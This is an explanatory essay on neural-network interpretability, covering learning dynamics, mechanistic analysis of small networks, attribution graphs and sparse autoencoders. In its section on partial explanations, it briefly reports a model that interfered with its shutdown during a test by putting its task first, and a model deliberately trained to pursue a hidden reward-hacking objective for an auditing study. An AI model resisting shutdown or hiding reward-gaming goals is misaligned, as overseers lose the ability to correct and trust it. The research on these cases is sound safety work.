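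"What does it mean to understand a neural network?" compares tic-tac-toe with Go to explain why a trained network's weights may have no compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite many instruction books, and any short list leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because it draws on many facts that nobody could work out from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them.

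They also report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people can't understand even the compressed versions. But 100,000 is only the smallest size particular methods had reached, and a shorter description may exist. Size is also a poor guide to how easy something is to understand. A telephone directory with 100,000 entries is easy to understand because every entry works the same way.

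Lillicrap and Kording count a description of a trained network as useful only if a programmer could use it to build the network without training it. Many good explanations would fail this test. A doctor, for example, can explain why a patient's heart stopped without being able to build a heart. Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone may eventually find a compact description, and researchers have since worked out mechanisms inside parts of several networks.

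*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines compactness more precisely, as the length of a rule's description plus the length of the data's description once the rule is known. Suppose a network has to spot tanks in photographs, and the brightness of the sky is usually a good clue. The brightness rule takes 20 bits to state, plus 0.5 bits per photograph to correct its mistakes. A rule about the shape of tanks takes 200 bits to state, but only 0.1 bits per photograph to correct. The brightness rule gives the shorter total description when there are fewer than 450 photographs, and the shape rule does when there are more.

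Marty and colleagues predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to more complex features when they have enough data to justify the change. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. This is a training explanation because it uses the amount of data to predict what a network will learn, without examining the weights.

### A network whose learning can be calculated

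The best worked example is a network simple enough that its learning can be solved exactly. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied deep linear networks, which have at least one hidden layer but whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and is trained to output the item's properties.

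A slightly extended version of one of their examples has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this information into separate associations. Each one links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and has a strength $s$. The association that separates animals from plants has a strength of 1.73. The one that separates the canary from the salmon is weaker, at 1, because it involves two items and two properties rather than all four items and six of the properties.

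If $a$ is the amount of an association that the network has learned so far, it grows according to

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a), \qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting value, and $\tau$ sets the time scale, which is shorter when the learning rate is higher. The amount still to be learned is $s-a$. The factor $a$ appears because the error signal for each layer of weights depends on the size of the weights in the other layer, so both sets of weights change slowly while they are small. A network without a hidden layer has only one layer of weights, so its equation, $\tau\,db/dt = s-b$, has no such factor.

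The values below are the share of each association learned when $a_0 = 0.001$ and the network without a hidden layer starts from zero.

| Time, in units of $\tau$ | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | Either one, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The network with a hidden layer nearly finishes learning to separate animals from plants before it has learned a third of the difference between a canary and a salmon. A network without a hidden layer learns both distinctions at the same rate. In earlier simulations by Timothy Rogers and McClelland, a nonlinear network also learned broad distinctions before fine ones, as children often do. But the order depends on how strong each distinction is in the data, and Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which a narrower distinction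 is stronger and so is learned first.

The equation also predicts a temporary mistake. The network learns that a salmon is an animal before it learns which animal. Since one of the two animals flies, the network's output for "a salmon can fly" rises to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never makes this mistake. Unlike the dip in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, the mistake doesn't require any change in the training data.

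Papert wanted a theory that would predict how long a task takes to learn. A deep linear network that starts at a small strength $\epsilon$ takes a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$ to come within $\epsilon$ of its full strength $s$. This formula can't answer his question about exclusive-or, because no linear network can compute it. Adding a hidden layer of linear units changes how a network learns but doesn't let it compute anything new. The solution also assumes small initial weights, a low learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues say that their model captures very little of human knowledge about meaning. For example, it can't work out causes or keep track of who did what to whom.

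### Extending the theory to nonlinear networks

Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages, with long periods of almost constant error followed by sudden drops. A common explanation is that training passes close to a series of saddles. A saddle is a point where the error surface is flat but not at a minimum, because it still falls in some direction.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why such points are common. A network with 100 hidden units can implement the best solution available to a network with one, for example if the other 99 have zero weights. In the larger network, this solution is usually a saddle. Training can pause there, then bring another unit into use and move on to the best solution with two. In some architectures, the unit is a convolutional filter or an attention head (one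 of the parallel attention calculations in a transformer layer).

The stages separate for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, the strengths in the data separate them, as in the table. In networks whose units respond to products of their own weights, small differences between the initial weights separate them by becoming much larger. For example, suppose two weights each grow at a rate equal to their own square. If they start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second has reached only about 0.04 when the first reaches 1.

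If all the associations are equally strong, a linear network should therefore learn them together, but a simplified attention layer should still learn in stages. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed this. However, their analysis of learning over time covers only networks with two layers of weights. Large random initial weights generally remove the stages, and networks that use the common activation function tanh probably don't follow the pattern.

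Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict when each drop in the error will occur and how large it will be. In their approximation, each unused hidden unit slowly adjusts to the remaining error until one grows large enough to affect the output. The units in use then reduce the error together, and the process repeats. They applied this to networks learning modular addition, where counting starts again from zero after a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. These networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies, and the theory correctly predicts that they learn the waves from largest to smallest. Kunin and colleagues have proved that their approximation becomes exact for one simple type of network, but there is no general proof yet.

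For deeper networks, theorists mostly understand the beginning of training. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first period of almost constant error lasts when the first $r$ layers have small initial weights of size $\varepsilon$:

$$t \propto \begin{cases} 1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3\end{cases}$$

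Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the wait if two layers have small weights, and makes it 100 times as long if four do. The other layers hardly affect the wait. The calculation applies only if the inputs have some direct correlation with the answer. In exclusive-or they have none, since knowing one input doesn't help to predict the output.

Rawal and DeWeese also found that in a network with a single output, all the nonlinear features of the task begin to grow together, in fixed proportions. A task with several features therefore doesn't necessarily produce several stages of learning. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deep ReLU networks, another common type. They show that when these networks leave the first saddle by the best route, one pattern of weights dominates in each of the deeper layers. The guaranteed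 advantage is small. In layer 16, the dominant pattern is only guaranteed to be twice as strong as any other. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has established that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

### One way of training, many networks

The same code and data can produce different networks from different seeds. Saxe and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random initial weights. When these weights were small, the hidden units of the two networks responded differently, but items with similar representations in one network also had similar representations in the other. When the initial weights were large, even these similarities differed, although both networks gave the same answers. The researchers' theory explains which items end up with similar representations and why it can't predict what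 a particular hidden unit will respond to.

Theories like these may exaggerate the influence of the seed, because they usually treat training as a smooth path without noise. Real training takes larger steps, and each step uses only a few examples, which adds noise. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) suggests that this can erase some of the effects of the initial weights.

A training explanation therefore applies to a class of networks, which is enough to explain a mistake they all make, such as the flying salmon. Suppose an image network labels a particular husky as a wolf. If 20 networks trained with different seeds all make this mistake, the cause is probably in the data or another choice they share. If only three do, an account of the training may explain why about 15 per cent of such networks make it. Explaining why this network is one of the three requires studying its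 own weights or following its own training run.

Which kind of explanation matters more depends on who needs it. An engineer designing the next network can make good use of facts about a whole class of networks. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a network wants to know about that network and that patient.

Small changes to the data can also matter. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, cite an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After retraining, the network gave a different answer on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed the alteration to have this effect, so most small changes probably matter much less. But a person comparing the two training sets by eye would have had no reason to expect different networks.

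### Opaque models and opaque learning

Knowing a rule is also different from knowing its consequences. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

Ten steps lead from 0.51 to about 0.53, but from 0.52 to about 0.996. The formula is easy to understand, but one has to work through the steps to find out where a starting value leads.

They use this difference to separate two problems. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network has learned and uses to produce its answers. Learning opacity means not understanding how the weights changed during training, and therefore why it produced this network.

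Researchers can explain how a trained network works without being able to explain why training produced it. For example, they can explain how the symmetry detector's 1:2:4 weights work, but it is much less clear why training produced that ratio, even though the learning rule is fully known.

This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's claim that researchers already understand how networks come about. Researchers understand the instructions, but often can't predict what will happen when a computer carries them out. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, changing the range of the random initial weights changed the error on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a similar change determined whether a network learned at all. Designers often have to guess a setting and adjust it by trial and error.

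Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training. Training is sensitive to how the designer chooses the initial weights, it is sensitive to the data and their order, and it involves feedback, because each weight's change depends on all the other weights and then affects their next changes. They argue that feedback makes the course of learning hard to derive mathematically, so researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics, with the usual risks of biased tests and results that others can't repeat. They suspect that some of the opacity is permanent, because no one could remove these properties without changing how networks learn.

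Deep linear networks show that this kind of feedback doesn't always prevent people from understanding how a network learns. Each layer's changes depend on the other layer's weights, and the network is sensitive to the size of its initial weights. Saxe and colleagues still found an exact solution for small initial weights, and could predict which mistakes the network would make during training. However, nobody has a comparable solution for a large network of the kind now in use.

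## Reading a mechanism from trained weights

An investigator can examine the weights that training produced even when nobody can calculate how training will turn out. To give a mechanistic explanation, the investigator identifies what each part of the trained network computes, then tests the answer by changing those parts. Rumelhart and colleagues explained their symmetry detector this way in 1986. They also published its weights, so anyone can work through the explanation on a particular pattern.

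### The symmetry detector, worked through

The six inputs have these weights to the two hidden units:

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the first hidden unit | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| To the second hidden unit | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Each hidden unit has a weight of −8.8 to the output unit, which has a bias of 6.4. Both hidden units have a negative bias.

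For the symmetrical pattern 101101, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0 from the inputs, and the second also receives 0. If the hidden biases are −1.1, both units have an activation of 0.25. The output unit then receives 6.4 − 8.8 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.0, which gives an activation of 0.88. Turning off the last input changes the pattern to 101100, and nothing cancels the 14.2 from the first input. The first hidden unit's activation rises to almost 1, and the output falls to 0.08.

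| Pattern | Input to first hidden unit | Input to second hidden unit | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 101100 | 14.2 | −14.2 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 110100 | 3.4 | −3.5 | 0.91, 0.01 | 0.16 |

The last row is the hardest case for the network. All three mirror pairs disagree, but their contributions nearly cancel.

This explanation also predicts how damage would affect the network. Reversing an asymmetrical pattern changes the sign of both totals, so each hidden unit detects 28 of the 56 asymmetrical patterns. Without the second hidden unit, the network should misclassify 28 asymmetrical patterns as symmetrical and still classify the other 36 patterns correctly. The explanation is a complete answer, for this network, to McCloskey's question of which properties of a network produce its behaviour, and how.

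The answer doesn't fit every network that solves the task. In an informal replication, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, 20 of 30 seeds produced a network that got all 64 patterns right. Of these, 17 had weights in the ratio 1:2:4, though the largest weights weren't always on the same pair of inputs. The other three had somewhat different ratios. The replication coded the inputs as −1 and 1 and reports that training succeeded less often with the original coding of 0 and 1. It also used a higher learning rate and more momentum than the original, so its success rate is weak evidence about the 1986 network.

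Rumelhart and colleagues could also explain some failures by examining a network's mechanism. *Learning Internal Representations* describes a network that adds two binary numbers of two digits each. It had two hidden units, and only the first could send activation to the second. One hidden unit has to detect when both low digits are 1, because this determines the lowest digit of the answer and whether to carry. In about half of the runs, the second hidden unit detected this. The first then could not receive the carry, and the network got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it gave 4. This error arose because the designers had allowed the hidden units to connect in only one direction. With a third hidden unit, the network always learned the task.

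They also warn that such readable networks are unusual, and that hidden units are more often "not readily interpreted", especially when the network has more of them than it needs. The information is then usually in the pattern of activity across many units.

### Larger hidden layers

By 1990, when Stephen Hanson and David Burr reviewed what connectionist networks learn, researchers had several ways to study such patterns. One was to group the inputs that produced similar activity in the hidden layer. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had done this with NETtalk, their network for reading English aloud, and found that the network separated vowels from consonants.

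In 1995, István Berkeley and colleagues studied a network trained to judge whether simple logical arguments were valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted its activation for every argument in the training set, and the points fell into distinct bands. The arguments in a band usually had some property in common, such as the same main connective ("or", "if ... then"). Berkeley writes in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the network had developed rules that were often close to the textbook rules of deduction.

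This is evidence against Green's claim that the hidden layer of his logic network could not be characterised in logical terms. But Berkeley's group used an unusual kind of unit, which responds most strongly to a middle range of total input, and this may be partly why the bands were so clear.

Berkeley suggests that the traditional rules might be the only way to judge validity, but he also warns that most functions can be computed in many ways. His example is multiplication. To multiply 13 by 12 by the method he attributes to pocket calculators, one repeatedly halves 13, ignoring remainders, and doubles 12:

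| Halving | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Adding the doubled numbers under odd numbers gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell this method from the one children learn at school.

### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a much larger network, a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights, does arithmetic. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more. Each number had its own input unit, so the encoding did not indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

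The researchers first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as an input number increased, so they used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the weights from the input units were concentrated on six. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, whose waves complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers.

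A wave of frequency $k$ places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. It represents angles only by their sines and cosines, so it has to combine these with two standard identities. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ is the angle of $b$, they are

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

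$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

Attention and the hidden units do this together. The output weights then give each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine is 1 when $c$ is correct. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, with $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps on a circle of 113, one step short of a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4.

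These formulas fitted the network well. A single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units. A close fit could still be misleading, so the researchers changed the trained network and measured its loss, the error that training had reduced. If the formulas were right, ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, should carry all the information needed to compute the output.

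| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73. Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than this kind of guessing, while keeping only those directions made it do slightly better than before. This is strong evidence that the ten directions contain what the network uses. The differences among the first three rows matter much less, because the network was almost perfect in all of them. The account is approximate, since 79 hidden units fit the formulas less well than the others.

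Understanding the mechanism also helped to explain the training. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs for thousands of sweeps through the data, then suddenly improved. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage when it could use only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The circular method developed gradually from about 1,400 sweeps onwards. The sudden improvement came after about 9,400, when weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised answers. It also depended on the designers' choices, because the network never improved in this way without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions.

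### The same task, another algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested whether similar networks always learn this method. They trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had attention that gave every token the same fixed weight regardless of the input. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but they used the circles differently.

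Networks with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This method requires multiplying one input by another, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

Networks with fixed attention took the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. Adding 9 and 9 also gives 6, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum therefore has its own line, and the network computes the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The regions around the lines look like slices, so the researchers call this method the Pizza. It needs absolute values to treat the two ends of a line alike, but it doesn't need multiplication. Two hidden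 units that output zero for negative totals can together compute an absolute value.

The two methods predict different scores for the correct answer:

$$\text{Clock: } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|$$

| Pair adding up to 6 on a clock face | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails in the last row because the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The researchers used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they restricted a network with fixed attention to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite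 on one circle aren't opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. If $M$ is the matrix of attention weights and $J$ is a matrix of ones, they replaced $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

The networks used the Pizza at low $\alpha$ and the Clock at high $\alpha$, with a fairly sharp change in between. The change came at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. The researchers think this is because greater width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention.

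The designers specified neither the Clock nor the Pizza, but their attention setting largely determined which one a network learned. The Clock is therefore partly imposed by the designers, even though it emerged through training and took careful work to find. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly the same mechanism in networks with different depths, amounts of training data and moduli. None of those checks weakened attention, so they would not have revealed the Pizza.

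Many networks used neither method in its pure form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. These figures cover networks with many unusual attention settings, so they don't describe ordinary transformers. But they show that a fully explained network may not be typical even of networks that solve the same problem.

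*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions that networks learn for modular addition are versions of one abstract algorithm. It also notes that networks without attention have used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. A more abstract description covers more networks but supports fewer predictions about any one of them.

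Modular multiplication seemed harder to explain, because networks that learned it appeared to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order before looking for waves. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

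To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write them as powers of 3, add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's weights are again concentrated on a few waves. The network had turned multiplication into addition, and its weights looked disorderly only because investigators had examined them with the numbers in counting order.

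### Tracing one answer in a language model

Investigators knew these arithmetic networks' task exactly and could check every possible input, neither of which is possible with a language model. A language model's hidden units are also hard to label individually, because superposition lets one unit help represent many things. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which aim to explain how a model chooses its next word on a single prompt.

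1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's layers of hidden units. Its own units, called features, learn to reproduce what those layers contribute, with only a few features active at a time. The method is closely related to sparse autoencoders.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights. They keep these fixed in the substitute and add error terms that make up any difference between its layers and the original ones. On this prompt, the substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model.
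3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the input to feature $t$ is a simple sum,

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s w_{st} + e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature or an input token, $w_{st}$ is the strength of its effect on $t$, $b_t$ is a constant and $e_t$ is the contribution of the error terms.

4. They remove the features that contribute little. To name the others, they read passages of text that activate them, and they group features with similar meanings.
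5. They change the activity of some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of their examples was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for the word "capital" to activate others that favoured the answer "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity for California from a different prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it had worked out the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so this step was not the only route to the answer.

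The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from these successes. Understanding a graph took them a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words.

Even a successful graph is incomplete. If a feature receives 2 units of input from Texas features, 1 from "capital" features and 1 from error terms, a quarter of its input comes from computation that the graph doesn't explain. Without the error terms, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original model in only about half of cases. And because the method takes the attention weights as given, it can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why attention selected it. In July 2025 the group extended the method to explain some attention weights as well.

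Describing a model by its features can also break a simple mechanism into many pieces. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. Because tokens vary in length, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. The researchers found many features that were each active over a certain range of counts, much as place cells are each active when an animal is in a certain part of a room. As the count rose, the model's overall activity moved along a curve. Some attention heads rotated this curve to compare the count with the width of the line. The curve, which resembles the circles in the arithmetic networks, gives a much shorter description of the mechanism than a list of features and their connections.

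Other researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to read. In November 2025 a group at OpenAI described small transformers trained with nearly all weights held at zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, the part of the network responsible was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network that performed equally well overall. Networks trained this way need much more computing power to reach the same performance. The designers also deliberately imposed the organisation that makes these circuits small, so the circuits don't show how an ordinary model does the same task.

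### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An intervention can confirm an explanation without ruling out other explanations. Suppose a network computes exclusive-or with two hidden units. One comes on when only the first input is on, and the other comes on when only the second input is on. The output unit adds their activities and comes on if the total is above 0.5.

One investigator says that the hidden units detect two separate cases and the output unit combines them. Another says that the total activity of the hidden layer already represents the answer and the output unit just passes it on. The second investigator can test this by giving the network the input 00, which leaves both hidden units at 0, and then setting each to 0.5 to raise their total to 1. The output comes on, as the second investigator would predict. Turning on either hidden unit also turns on the output, as the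 first investigator would predict. Neither test settles their disagreement about where the network works out the answer.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked systematically for networks that more than one explanation fits. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried two approaches used in interpretability research, and neither produced a unique answer. The first finds the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and then interprets it. Different parts could each reproduce the behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. The second starts with a possible algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it fits. Several algorithms could pass the intervention tests, and one algorithm could pass them in different places.

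One reply is that these tasks were too simple. A function of two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases, so many algorithms fit it. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has to get 12,769 cases right, which rules out far more algorithms. But larger networks contain many more places where an algorithm might appear to fit, so it isn't obvious that the problem shrinks as networks grow.

It also helps to use more than one kind of test. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them, but the size of the scores could. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, and they consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network will do and how to change it, an engineer may be able to use either. The difference between them matters when they predict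 different results for a new input or intervention, which an investigator can then test. In the exclusive-or example, the investigators could always make the same predictions and may have little to disagree about except how to describe the network.

### Settling for part of the mechanism

Since 2025 some leading researchers have stopped treating complete explanation as the goal. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads an interpretability group at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the group announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It said it would instead choose practical problems where it could measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

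One of its examples concerned a model that had interfered with attempts to shut it down during a test, which could have been a sign of a drive for self-preservation. The group read the model's written reasoning and varied the instructions, and found that the model had treated finishing its task as the higher priority. When the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, the interference stopped. The researchers learned this without tracing any weights. Their result explains which circumstances led to the behaviour, but not how the model weighs two conflicting instructions.

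Anthropic ran a more direct test of partial methods in March 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting supposed flaws in the reward models used to train it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used features from a sparse autoencoder, and none had anything close to a full account of the model. But the experiment can't show how much the features contributed, because those teams could also search the training data.

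Others still think complete explanations are worth pursuing. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, argued in reply to Nanda's group that a real understanding of mechanisms would generalise to situations nobody had tested. The arithmetic networks are some evidence for this. Someone who knows that a network uses the Pizza algorithm can predict, without testing it, that it will have trouble with opposite numbers.

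The amount of explanation needed depends on the claim. To show that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, the researchers had to find one path and change the features along it. Showing that a model will never deceive its users would require ruling out every other path, including those that run through the error terms. Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability was unlikely to provide that assurance, and that developers should use it as one safeguard among several.

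## When the method of analysis supplies the structure

An attribution graph describes a language model in terms of features, which belong to a second network that researchers train. The researchers choose that network's size, objective and data, much as the model's designers did for the model. If the features are orderly, the order may come from the model, from the text the researchers fed into it, or from the researchers' own choices.

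### What a sparse autoencoder does

Researchers often get such features from a sparse autoencoder. Like the autoencoders in Hinton's survey, it learns to reproduce its input, but its hidden layer is usually much wider than the input and only a few hidden units are active at once. The input $x$ is the activity of one layer of the model. The autoencoder computes its hidden activities $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

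$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the simplest version, $f$ sets negative totals to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one hidden unit adds to the reconstruction. If the model stores many rarely active features in superposition, each is a direction in the layer's activity, and researchers hope that each hidden unit will learn one of them. Training reduces

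$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the second term by making the activities small and the directions long. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activities, a method called TopK.

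The width of the hidden layer and the strength of the penalty, λ, can determine which features appear. Suppose a model represents "black" and "cat" by two perpendicular directions, and a passage about a black cat has a component of 1 along each. An autoencoder with one unit for each direction needs two activities of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A wider autoencoder may also have a unit for the diagonal between them, which can reproduce the same representation alone with an activity of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. An investigator would then report a "black cat" feature, although the model represents the colour and the animal separately.

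Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers rely on indirect measures. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activity that the reconstruction captures. Another is an automated interpretability score, for which a language model describes what the passages that activate a feature have in common, and a language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active.

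### Features from a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these measures against an untrained baseline. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of openly available transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one version of these kept the trained vectors for each token.

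They also needed a case in which the method should fail, so they used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The token "cat", for example, never had the same vector twice.

In the largest model, interpretability scores for random weights overlapped with those for trained weights, while scores for the scrambled tokens were close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower on interpretability than the trained ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model before and after training.

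A network with random weights still receives the same vector whenever a given token occurs. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that responds only to the token "file", which a language model can easily describe. To check for this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference.

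Some defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that this was already known. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had tried the method on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token features and couldn't make much sense of the rest. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the new results but attributes them partly to the automated scoring. Heap and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Their result shows that a high average score doesn't establish that the features reflect learning. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a more demanding test, in which replacing them changed the model's answer as predicted.

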